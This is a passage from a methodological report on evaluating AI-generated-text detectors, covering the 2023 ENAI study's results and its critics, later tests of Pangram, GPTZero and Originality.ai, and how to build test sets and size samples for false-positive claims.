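Most of the tools gave a percentage, which the group converted into one of five labels. For a human-written document, the labels were:

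- 80–100% human: true negative
- 60–80% human: partially true negative
- 40–60% human: unclear
- 20–40% human: partially false positive
- 0–20% human: false positive

For AI-written documents, the scale ran from false negative to true positive. Four tools gave results only in words, which the group matched to the labels. GPTZero, for example, had three possible results. The group labelled the middle one, "may include parts written by AI", a partially false positive for a human-written document and a partially true positive for an AI-written one.

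With five labels instead of two, there is no standard formula for accuracy. Weber-Wulff and colleagues calculated it in four ways:

- Strict (which they call binary): only a fully correct label counts.
- Lenient (binary inclusive): a partially correct label counts as correct.
- Half credit (semi-binary): a partially correct label earns half a point.
- Doubling (logarithmic): a completely wrong label earns 1 point, and each step towards the right answer doubles the score, up to 16.

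A tool that rates a human-written essay as 70% human scores 0 points under the strict method, 1 under the lenient method, 0.5 under the third and 8 out of 16 under the fourth.

### Accuracy by class

The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 tools. The lenient averages are calculated from the counts that Weber-Wulff and colleagues published for each tool.

| Class | Strict | Lenient | Half credit | Doubling |
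|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 94% | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Machine-translated | 69% | 84% | 77% | 79% |
| Unedited AI, set 1 | 63% | 80% | 71% | 75% |
| Unedited AI, set 2 | 70% | 79% | 74% | 77% |
| Manually edited AI | 30% | 48% | 39% | 45% |
| Machine-paraphrased AI | 15% | 29% | 22% | 31% |

In their text, Weber-Wulff and colleagues put accuracy at 96% for human writing, 74% for unedited AI writing, 42% after manual editing and 26% after machine paraphrasing. (Averaging all four columns gives 41% and 24% for the last two, which makes no practical difference.)

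Machine translation reduced accuracy on human text by about 20 points. The drop ranged from 13 points under the lenient scoring method to 25 under the strict one, because many tools gave less certain results without flagging the text as AI-written. Of the 126 results on translated documents, 87 were fully correct, 19 leaned towards "human", 6 were unclear and 14 were false positives. The untranslated human documents produced only 3 false positives in 126 runs. Weber-Wulff and colleagues conclude that machine translation leaves traces of AI in a text, and warn of the risk to students and researchers who write in a second language and translate their own work.

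The result for paraphrased text surprised the researchers most. Most detectors classified AI text as human after it was run through Quillbot, even though Quillbot is itself an AI tool. The 13 tools other than GPTZero flagged only 28 of 117 paraphrased documents.

### Accuracy by tool

The next table gives each tool's strict and lenient accuracy, then the number of documents it got wrong. "Flagged" includes partially false positives, and "missed" includes unclear results.

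| Tool | Strict | Lenient | Human flagged (of 9) | Translated flagged (of 9) | Unedited AI missed (of 18) | Edited AI missed (of 9) | Paraphrased AI missed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 76% | 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Compilatio | 74% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 72% | 74% | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Crossplag | 69% | 70% | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Go Winston | 67% | 74% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
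| Check for AI | 59% | 74% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| ZeroGPT | 59% | 74% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| GPTZero | 54% | 78% | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI Text Classifier | 54% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Writer | 50% | 61% | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| DetectGPT | 46% | 74% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Writefull GPT Detector | 43% | 65% | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| PlagiarismCheck.org | 39% | 63% | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
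| Content at Scale | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

Eight of the 14 tools flagged no human or translated text. GPTZero produced 9 of the 17 false positives, including all 3 on untranslated writing. It missed 3 of the 36 AI documents, far fewer than any other tool. It flagged text much more readily than the other tools, so it caught more disguised AI writing but also wrongly flagged more people's work.

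Content at Scale flagged no documents as AI-written. It rated 25 of the 36 AI documents as human to some degree and 11 as unclear. Its 33% accuracy came entirely from the human documents, which made up a third of the test. A program that labelled every document "AI" would have scored 67% and tied for fifth place with Go Winston. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows the mix of documents.

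The unclear results matter most for ZeroGPT. Of its 13 misses, 10 were unclear and 3 were wrong. Weber-Wulff and colleagues leave unclear results out of their formula for the false negative rate, but their published counts include them. A teacher might well treat unclear and wrong results differently, since an unclear result doesn't suggest that the student wrote the text.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues write that the method of calculating accuracy had almost no influence on the ranking, but this is true only at the top and bottom. Turnitin was always first, Compilatio second and Content at Scale last. In the middle, the lenient method moved GPTZero from eighth to third and DetectGPT from eleventh to joint fourth, while Crossplag fell from fourth to joint ninth.

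### A slip about GPTZero

Weber-Wulff and colleagues state that half of GPTZero's positive classifications would be false accusations, and call the tool unsuitable for academic use. They have confused the false positive rate with the share of flags that were wrong. GPTZero flagged 9 of the 18 human-written and translated documents, a false positive rate of 50%. It flagged 42 documents altogether, so those 9 errors were 21% of its flags, which matches the 79% precision in the article's own table.

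All nine wrong flags had the cautious wording that the text "may include parts written by AI". Six were on translated documents, for which that statement is not absurd.

Their judgement of GPTZero still holds after the correction, however. Two thirds of the test documents were AI-written, which made its flags look more trustworthy than they would be in most classrooms. At the same error rates, GPTZero would produce about 92 correct flags and 450 wrong ones in a set of 100 AI-written and 900 human-written essays, a precision of 17%.

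### Changes from the 2020 design

| | Element | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Documents of known origin | The group copied, disguised or wrote them | The group wrote, generated or disguised them |
| Kept | Graded scores | 0 to 5 points | Five labels from true to false |
| Kept | Several raters | Two or three for each language | Two or three for each pair of document classes |
| Dropped | Test languages | Eight | English only |
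| Dropped | Multi-source documents | Paragraphs from five sources | None, and no mixed text |
| Dropped | Usability checklist | 23 weighted criteria | A few observations |
| Added | Error types | No separate rate for false alarms | False positive and false negative rates |
| Added | Precision | None | Two versions, with and without partial flags |

The raters' work changed more than the table suggests. In 2020 they ignored the tools' percentages, but in 2023 the percentage determined the label, so they had little left to judge.

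The loss of the eight languages is serious for a European group whose earlier results had varied so much by language. Seven languages other than English appear in the 2023 test, but only as the originals of the translated essays, so a Czech or Turkish university could not learn from it how a detector handles essays in its own language. The lack of mixed text matters to universities everywhere. Weber-Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that students probably go back and forth between their own writing and a chatbot's, and that they did not test this.

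The group noted some usability problems without scoring them. Compilatio once reported "NaN% reliability" (NaN means "not a number"). Because the same page showed a robot's head, the researchers counted the result as a correct detection.

The additions improve on the 2020 design. In 2023, people wrote a third of the documents, and readers can look up how each tool classified them. But nine or 18 human texts per tool are still far too few to show that a false positive rate is low.

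### Unfit for academic use?

Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable" and should not be used in academic settings. Weber-Wulff was blunter in MIT Technology Review's *AI-text detection tools are really easy to fool* (2023): "They're not detectors of AI." The group did allow that a report can give a teacher a hint, provided the teacher then talks with the student and never uses the report as the only basis for an accusation.

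They had three reasons: the tools wrongly flag some human writing, they miss most AI writing that has been lightly disguised, and they provide no evidence that an accused student could dispute. Only the first two reasons depend on the test results, so the third would apply even to a much more accurate detector.

The numbers alone support a narrower conclusion. Most of the tools rarely flagged human English prose, and several found nearly all the unedited ChatGPT text. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, who had no part in the study, told MIT Technology Review that many of the tools were not very accurate but that they were "not all a complete disaster either". He pointed to Turnitin's low false positive rate. (Turnitin, unsurprisingly, made the same point. Rowell, in *European study helps emphasise need to rethink AI writing and assessment*, noted on the company's blog that its detector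 had scored higher than the others.)

### Newton's objection

Derek Newton, who writes The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating, saw the same results as good news for detectors. In *Paper Shows AI Detectors Work Very Well. The Study's Author Disagrees*, he argued that averaging the results of 14 tools hides how well the best ones work, and compared this to judging cars by averaging a Yugo with a Ferrari. He left out the translated, edited and paraphrased texts because he considers them neither human nor AI. On the other 27 documents, Turnitin, Check for AI and the GPT-2 Output Detector each labelled all nine human texts correctly and missed one AI text, an accuracy of 96%.

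Newton is right that a university buys one detector, so the average of 14 may not describe the one it uses. Content at Scale accounts for 18 of the 52 misses on unedited AI text, and without it the miss rate falls from 21% to 15%. Newton is also right that one overall accuracy score doesn't show how accuracy differs between plain ChatGPT essays and disguised ones.

However, he picked the three winners only after seeing the results, and the 96% depends on which documents he left out. If the translated essays count as human writing, strict accuracy on human and unedited AI text is 97% for Turnitin, 92% for the GPT-2 Output Detector and 72% for Check for AI. Check for AI gave none of the nine translations a fully correct label, and the GPT-2 Output Detector flagged two of them. A university with many international students would want to know this before choosing a detector.

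Leaving out the disguised AI texts is harder to defend, because students who know about detectors do edit their texts. The Cheat Sheet compares these texts to a speeding car that brakes as it enters the radar zone, but drivers do brake when they see a speed camera. Newton's standard for a detector that works, doing better than a coin toss, is also too low for a tool whose results can lead to a disciplinary case.

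Weber-Wulff replied to Newton by email with an example. If each of the 14,000 students at her university had one text checked, 840 texts would be wrongly classified, and even a 1% rate of false accusations would mean 140 traumatised students. Newton objected, fairly, that the 840 came from the average of all 14 tools and that a flag is not yet an accusation. The 840 also appears to rest on the strict accuracy of 94% for human text, but of the eight results that fell short, four leaned towards "human", one was unclear and only three were flags, all by GPTZero. At that rate, about 330 of the 14,000 texts would be flagged. The figure of 140 assumes a 1% rate, and it shows why small error rates matter at a large university. The test was too small to show whether a given tool's rate was above or below 1%.

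### Are the results out of date?

Two years later, University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) raised a different objection. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, they cited the 2023 test and described independent studies of detectors as outdated and concerned with tools that use antiquated techniques. They ran Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and a freely available classifier on 1,992 human passages and on matching passages from each of four newer language models. The human passages came from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of reviews.

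One of their measures is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI passage a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Pangram scored at least 0.997 for every combination of model and genre, and it made almost no errors on medium and long passages. GPTZero scored between 0.96 and 1. The free classifier, trained on GPT-2 output, often did about as well as chance and sometimes worse. It resembles the GPT-2 Output Detector that came third in 2023.

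There is strong evidence against using the 2023 figures to judge a detector on sale today. GPTZero's 50% false positive rate comes from a test of its March 2023 product on 18 documents, half of them translations. The version of ChatGPT that generated the test text is also out of date. In 2023, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face told MIT Technology Review that the group should have included AI tools other than ChatGPT.

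But Jabarian and Imas's test differed from the 2023 test in more than its newer tools. They took their human passages from public collections, which the 2023 group had avoided because detectors or language models may have trained on them. Their six genres did not include student essays, and they did not test machine-translated human writing. They did test AI text disguised with StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to evade detection. Pangram performed well on this text, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable, so the 2023 finding that disguise lowers detection rates still held for two of the three commercial products.

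More recent tests had similar results. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors on human writing, AI text from a simple prompt, and AI text that imitated a particular author. The Decoder reported that all three detectors caught the simply prompted text almost every time but missed the imitations far more often. A University of Florida team (2026) also found current detectors easy to fool and warned of high-stakes risks in academia.

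The ENAI group does not seem to have published a second test of detectors. In September 2025, an ENAI page still listed the 2023 test as current work and mentioned no successor. That test was already finished, so the page was out of date and may also have omitted a later one.

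## Choosing AI-written and mixed test texts

Foltýnek and colleagues could measure coverage against the sources they had copied, but an essay from a language model has no source to list. A tester has to list the conditions under which each text was produced instead: the model, the prompt, the genre, language and length, and how much of the work a person did. Coverage is then the share of AI text that a detector flags under each condition.

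The documents need to be varied because a detector tends to miss AI text that differs from its training examples, much as a text-matching tool misses sources outside its index. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on two public collections. The best had F1 scores of 0.97 on one and 0.80 on the other. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of AI texts caught. Scores fell sharply on unfamiliar genres and models. The human texts in one collection were largely fiction, while the other drew on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the collection, relying on different features in each.

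Developers may have trained their detectors on public collections, so *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tests each detector only on sets that don't overlap with its training data. Newly generated texts avoid this overlap. The paper also measures missed AI text and false alarms on separate material, because misses depend on the model that generated the text, while false alarms depend on the kind of human writing.

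### Epoch AI's test of prompts, genres and models

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. The passages came from 99 authors, five from each, and were divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All dated from before 2022.

To produce the AI passages, Epoch AI showed a model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then gave the same model a plain prompt on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". With 99 authors and three models, this produced 297 passages in each condition. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that formatting couldn't affect the detectors' results, and it shortened the passages from GPT-5.5, which were about one and a half times the requested length.

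| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain prompt: missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitation: missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitation, fiction: missed (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Imitation, blogs: missed (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitation, scientific: missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |
| Imitation, Claude Opus 4.8: missed (of 99) | 5 | 8 | 12 |
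| Imitation, GPT-5.5: missed (of 99) | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Imitation, Gemini 3.1 Pro: missed (of 99) | 20 | 14 | 14 |

All three detectors did worst on scientific writing, but only when the models imitated an author. With plain prompts, no detector missed more than one scientific passage in 99. Comparing genres with plain prompts alone would therefore have revealed no weak genre, and testing imitation only on fiction would have revealed very few problems. Testers need to combine genres and prompt types rather than vary one at a time.

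Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. With so few passages, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Epoch AI counted only a clear "AI" verdict as a detection. If "Mixed" also counted, Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations would fall from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

The writers in Epoch AI's test were well known, and the models may have seen their work in training, so a model might imitate an ordinary student less well. The test included no student essays or mixed text.

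### A sample grid

The following grid assumes one language, four models that students at the institution use, three kinds of prompt (a plain request, the full assignment brief, and a request to imitate a writer's earlier work) and three genres (such as an essay, a lab report and a reflective piece).

| Part of the test | How to build it | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly AI-written | 4 models × 3 prompts × 3 genres × 5 topics | 180 |
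| Short versions | The same documents, cut to about 150 words | 180 |
| AI-assisted | 60 human drafts × 3 treatments: corrected, polished, expanded | 180 |
| Mixed | 10 outlines × 6 arrangements of human and AI paragraphs | 60 |
| Comparison for mixed | The same 10 outlines, written wholly by a model | 10 |
| Disguised | 60 of the wholly AI-written documents after machine paraphrasing | 60 |
| Total | | 670 |

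Testing five detectors this way takes 3,350 runs, compared with 756 in the 2023 test. A tester with less time could run just the first 180 documents in a second or third language.

The first row provides 60 documents for each genre and 60 for each kind of prompt, but only 20 for each combination of the two. If a detector misses 6 of 60, its true miss rate probably lies between 5% and 20%, which is precise enough to spot a serious weakness but not to rank two good products. A detector that misses none of 20 could still have a true miss rate of about 14%.

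All the models should write on the same topics, and the AI texts should be about as long as the human ones. Otherwise a detector may seem to recognise AI when it is reacting to length or subject. The tester should also note each model's exact version and the date, because results for one version may not hold for the next.

### Languages

Some detectors do not support every language. Ozaman (2026) checked vendors' support pages that October for *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* and found that Turnitin's AI detector supports English, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, Dutch, German and Turkish and returns no report for other languages. This excludes Czech, Italian, Latvian and Slovak, four of the eight languages in the 2020 test. A tester should record a missing report as a separate outcome, because a teacher who gets no report knows that the check failed, while one who gets a low score may think the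 essay is fine.

*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2020 language comparison. It covers English, German and Spanish from the 2020 list, and adds French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Each language has the same six genres and four generating models. If the genres differed between languages, a tester who found lower scores in German than in English couldn't tell whether the language or the genre was the cause.

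Wu and colleagues first tested whether detectors could separate human from AI text, then added a third class of human drafts that a model had polished, expanded or condensed. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100) for mDeBERTa, a multilingual classifier that they trained on part of the collection.

| Test texts | Human or AI | Human, AI or human revised by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same languages, genres and models as in training | 100.0 | 96.8 |
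| New generating models | 99.3 | 92.1 |
| New genres | 96.0 | 79.2 |
| New languages | 97.6 | 76.3 |

The classifier's score fell only slightly in a new language when it had two classes to choose from, but by about 20 points when it had three. A test limited to wholly human and wholly AI documents could therefore make a detector look ready for a language in which it can't recognise AI-assisted text. With three classes, mDeBERTa also did worse on short texts, scoring 66 at 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and 97 at 512. The researchers used a single model, Qwen-Max, for all the revisions, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that model rather than signs of revision in general.

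*CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) is a benchmark that covers seven Central European languages, including Czech and Slovak. Macko and Kopal's classifiers, trained on five of the languages but not Slovak, gave a random AI text a higher score than a random human text about 98% of the time in Czech, 97% in Slovak and 96% in German. Czech had come last in the 2020 test, probably because the text-matching tools lacked Czech sources, but here they could supply the Czech examples their classifiers needed. Czech AI text is evidently not inherently hard to detect. However, these results come from news and social media texts by older models, and they don't show whether a commercial product has trained on enough Czech.

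Ozaman's results for Kazakh show how poorly detectors can perform without such training. Five freely available detectors, all trained on English, flagged up to 81.4% of human passages at their default settings. After Ozaman raised the thresholds to flag only 1% of a sample of human Kazakh text, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages. Ozaman's own detector caught 85.2% of passages from models whose text was in its training data, but only 61.3% from two models built for Kazakh. If students have access to a model built for their language, the grid should include it.

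A fluent speaker of the language should read the AI texts before the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sometimes switched alphabets in the middle of a Kazakh word, and Ozaman excluded those passages. A detector might have flagged them only because of the glitch.

### Mixed text is not multi-source text

A text written by one model is the natural counterpart to the single-source document of 2020. For the multi-source document, the tester could combine paragraphs by five models, but then every paragraph would be AI-written. A text that alternates between a person's passages and a model's is closer to what students do, and it may have the opposite effect on the software.

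In text matching, each extra source gives the software another chance to find a match, and the rest of the document doesn't affect that match. But if a detector scores the document as a whole, human passages can dilute the result. Suppose it gives AI paragraphs 0.9 and human paragraphs 0.1, averages them, and flags any document above 0.5. A document with 10 AI paragraphs out of 25 scores 0.42 and is not flagged, even though the detector correctly identified all ten.

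A detector that scores passages separately still benefits somewhat from having several chances to catch AI text. If it catches 60% of AI paragraphs, it will almost certainly mark at least one of ten. But each human paragraph adds a chance of a false positive. At a false positive rate of 1% per paragraph, the risk of marking at least one of 15 human paragraphs is 14%. Both calculations assume that errors in different paragraphs are independent, but Saha and colleagues warn that a writer's style may cause the same error in one passage after another.

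The passages a detector scores may not match the paragraphs of a test text. Pangram divides a document into windows and labels each one, and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses the share of windows not labelled human as a book's score. Saha and colleagues found that most peer reviews of around 350 words fitted into one window. A window that size would hold three or four of the 100-word paragraphs from the 2020 design, and could easily contain both human and AI text.

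*Sem-Detect* (2026) provides direct evidence of dilution. It took human reviews of 90 papers and replaced a growing share of the reviewers' points with points from AI reviews. The detector flagged more reviews as the AI share rose, but it remained conservative at low and moderate shares because it also measured the style of the whole review, which was still mostly human.

Detecting AI writing in smaller units of text is also difficult. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which detectors did poorly when segments were short, authorship changed often or people had edited the AI sentences. *SenFlow* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 0.58 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.67 for Binoculars, both designed for whole documents, on documents with inserted AI sentences. Its own model, built to judge sentences in context, reached 0.94 on the benchmark.

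A detector can also label an unchanged sentence differently when the text around it changes. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) describes a few exploratory trials of Pangram 4.1 in which identical sentences fell into segments with different labels in different versions of a text. The trials provide no estimate of how often this happens, but a tester can easily check for it by placing the same paragraph in different surrounding text.

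### Rebuilding the ABCDE document

To adapt the 2020 group's 25-paragraph pattern, the tester writes an outline with 25 points. A person and a model separately write a paragraph of about 100 words on each point, and the tester chooses one of the two versions for each position. In the table, P stands for the person and M for the model.

| AI paragraphs | Pattern, repeated five times | Same share in blocks |
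|---|---|---|
| 5 of 25 | P M P P P | 20 by the person, then 5 by the model |
| 10 of 25 | P M P M P | 15 by the person, then 10 by the model |
| 20 of 25 | M M P M M | 5 by the person, then 20 by the model |

The 60 mixed documents in the grid come from ten outlines, six from each. The model and the person also each write one document alone from every outline, and the person's goes into the human test set. The tester should upload all eight documents from an outline at the same time, so that an update to a detector can't cause a difference in their results.

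If a detector flags the all-AI version but misses both versions with 10 AI paragraphs, dilution is the likely cause. If it catches the block version but misses the alternating one, the short passages are probably the cause, because the human share is the same in both. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, separates the two factors in a similar way. Its mixed texts have AI shares of 15–35% or 50–75%, with the AI writing either in one block at the end or spread through the text.

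For every paragraph, the tester records the writer, the first and last words, and, if an AI wrote it, the model version, prompt and date. This record is the ground truth for judging the detector's results on both highlighted passages and whole documents. The tester must make it while assembling the text, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the finished version.

As in the original design, authorship changes only between paragraphs, which is a limitation. The changes are less regular in some existing collections. *Mixture of Detectors* (2025) has texts that begin with human writing, begin with model writing or switch back and forth, and it marks the exact word where authorship changes. *LLMTrace* (2025) has 27,700 mixed texts in which changes can come anywhere, whereas several earlier collections allowed only one change per text. Both collections are public, so they are better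 suited to practice runs than to the test itself.

### When a person writes and a model polishes

Each paragraph of a mixed document has one writer, but in AI-assisted text a person and a model have both worked on the same sentences, which makes it harder to classify. *D2C-Routing* (2026) uses four categories based on who supplied the content and who supplied the wording. A person's draft polished by AI has human content and AI wording. A student who puts a chatbot's argument into their own words submits AI content in human wording. A detector that examines wording is unlikely to flag this, although many teachers would object to it more than to the polishing.

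Saha and colleagues tested detectors on peer reviews. Many conferences let reviewers use a language model to polish their writing but not to produce the content. The researchers took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models produce versions with different amounts of human input. The table shows the share of reviews that each detector labelled "AI", the most serious of its three labels. The AI and polished reviews come from the harder part of the collection, which used five models and at least four prompts for each level of human input.

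| How the review was made | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Model received the paper and reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Model also received advice on good reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Model expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Model polished a person's review | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Person's review, unchanged | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Pangram and GPTZero each labelled about 3% of the polished reviews "AI", but their other labels differed greatly. Pangram called 75% "Human" and about 22% "Mixed", while GPTZero called 10.5% "Human" and about 86% "Mixed". If a conference allows polishing, the "AI" labels are false positives. If it bans language models altogether, those same labels are correct, and the 75% that Pangram called "Human" are misses. The tester therefore can't calculate an error rate until the institution has decided what it allows.

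Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce rules that allow AI only for polishing. Their figures support this for decisions based on a detector alone, since even a 3% error rate would mean many false accusations at a large conference. Their classification of reviews expanded from key points is more debatable. On average, the model turned 163 words of a person's points into 679 words. The researchers consider "mixed" the best description of these reviews but count them as violations because the model added its own material.

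Models asked to polish a review may also add new points. They often did so when the researchers attached the paper, left out the instruction to preserve content or set a generous word limit, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results "AI". For the main test, the researchers therefore told models to keep the content and discarded any review that had grown by more than a quarter. Results also varied by model, with Pangram flagging 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B.

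Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues report far higher rates in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). They had Gemini 3 Flash refine 642 published abstracts from four disciplines. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. In the later group, Pangram's rate ranged from 70% in computer science to 92% in theology.

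Much of the gap between 3% and 80% may come from differences in how each team defined editing and a flag. In their prompt, Karr and colleagues asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, and they counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag. They present this rewriting as a stand-in for permitted editing but acknowledge that it goes beyond correcting grammar. A university that allows only spelling and grammar checks would learn little about its students from either figure.

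For this reason the grid has separate treatments for correction, polishing and expansion, and the tester should publish the prompt and results for each. It also helps to record what share of the text the model changed and how heavily. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies these two quantities to measure the overall amount of editing, and notes that different kinds of edits can have the same total. Light changes to every sentence could produce the same total as a complete rewrite of one paragraph in five, but a teacher might allow only the light changes.

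Even a detector that measured editing perfectly could not show whether a writer had thought through the argument. Las Vergnas imagines two researchers who submit the same text from a language model. One accepted the model's argument without checking it, while the other developed and tested it in a long exchange with the model. A test cannot require a detector to distinguish these cases, because the wording is identical.

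### Disguise as a test condition

Saha et al. and Karr et al. also ran texts through the same commercial program for making AI writing look human. On fully AI-written reviews, Pangram's "AI" labels fell from 100% to 45%, although it labeled another 48% "Mixed". GPTZero's fell only from 97% to 87%. On abstracts, both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI-edited and AI-written texts. The teams used different versions of Pangram and different rules for what counted as a flag, and abstracts are shorter than reviews. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a detector that can identify disguised AI text in one genre can do so in another.

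The condition should include both AI-assisted and wholly AI-written drafts. GPTZero labelled 3% of the polished human reviews "AI" before the same treatment and 66% after it. Reviewers who had only polished their drafts, and then used the program because they feared a false accusation, would have made one far more likely.

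## Choosing human-written test texts and measuring false positives

A detector that flagged every document would catch all the AI text in the grid, so the test also needs human-written documents to reveal false positives. The lower the false positive rate the tester wants to confirm, the more of these documents the test needs.

### How many texts a claim needs

Suppose a detector flags none of the n human texts in a test. If its true false positive rate is p, each text escapes a flag with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

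(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the false positive rate. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer once n is above about 30.

| Human texts, none flagged | Upper limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | Original documents in the 2020 test |
| 18 | 15% | Human-written and translated documents in the 2023 test |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Fewest texts that support a claim of "below 1%" |
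| 495 | 0.6% | Epoch AI's human passages, if they were independent |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | Fewest texts that support a claim of "below 0.1%" |

Eight of the 14 tools in the 2023 test flagged no human-written or translated text, but even a tool that wrongly flags one essay in seven could have achieved this by chance.

With 299 texts, the tester cannot claim a rate "below 1%" if the detector flags even one. The claim would require 473 texts with one flag, or 628 with two. The tester has to choose the number of texts before the test begins. A tester who sees a flag at text 250 and keeps adding texts until the figure looks better will end up with a limit that is too low.

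Good detectors also often fail a small test. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 299 human-written texts. With 3,000 texts, up to 20 flags still support a claim of "below 1%", and the same detector has about a 92% chance of flagging 20 or fewer. A sample of 3,000 is therefore a much better target than 299 for a tester who wants to confirm a low rate as well as catch a high one.

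Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, compared Pangram and GPTZero before using one of them to look for AI-written pages among the sources that AI search engines cite. In May 2026, they ran both detectors on 200 human texts, split equally between research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, and neither flagged any. They describe this as relatively consistent with the vendors' reported rates of roughly 1 in 10,000, but it is also consistent with any rate up to 1.5%. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would still flag none of the 200 in 13% of such checks. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 human texts without a flag. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the largest recent check of a commercial product, comes closer, with Pangram flagging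 one of 5,000 abstracts.

### Several texts by one writer

The formula assumes that each text is an independent trial. If a detector reacts to a writer's habits, such as short sentences or stock transitions, it will tend to flag several of that writer's texts or none of them. Five passages by one author then provide less information about the detector than five passages by different authors.

Statisticians allow for this by working out an effective number of texts:

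effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of texts per writer, and r measures how strongly results for the same writer are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors, so m is 5. If r is 0, the 495 passages are all independent, and the upper limit is 0.6%. If r is 0.25, they are equivalent to about 248 independent passages, and the limit doubles to 1.2%. If r is 1, they are equivalent to 99, and the limit is 3%.

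A study of university applications gives some idea of how large r is in practice. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six admissions cycles came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. In 2020, Pangram labelled 1.4% of the essays "AI" or "Mixed". If its errors had been independent, about 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one such essay. The actual figure was 6.3%, so r must have been close to zero.

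That helps testers who can't find thousands of different writers, but these essays answered five different questions, and five excerpts from one novel would probably resemble each other more. Using one text per person is safest, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) did with their collection of Reddit posts in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*.

A university should also calculate the rate per student, which can be higher than the rate per essay. In the same data, GPTZero's strictest setting, an "AI" label with high confidence, flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of the essays in each cycle before ChatGPT, but it flagged at least one essay from between 0.5% and 1.4% of the applicants. If a student submits 30 essays during a degree and each has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the student has about a 3% chance of receiving at least one.

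### Proving that a person wrote the text

Testers generate the AI texts themselves and keep a record of doing so, but somebody else usually wrote the human texts, often years ago. Testers therefore need a reason to believe that no model helped write them. There are three main ways to find such a reason, and each has a serious weakness.

Testers can write new documents and keep them offline until the test, as the ENAI researchers did in 2020 and 2023. This gives strong evidence of authorship, and no detector can have trained on the texts. But nine academics produced only 18 documents this way in 2023, so the method is impractical for a sample of 3,000. Recruiting volunteers yields more text but weaker evidence of authorship, because a volunteer working at home may use a chatbot. The texts are also certain to be new to a detector only in the first test, because uploading them gives the vendor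 a copy.

Text written before ChatGPT is plentiful, but most of it is public, and developers train detectors on public text. If a detector was trained on a passage labeled as human-written, the test partly measures memorization, and the false positive rate comes out too low. The 200 texts in Allaham and Diakopoulos's check came from RAID, a well-known AI-text detection benchmark published in 2024, which developers could have used for training. Public text can also raise the false positive rate, since it may be more predictable for a model trained on it.

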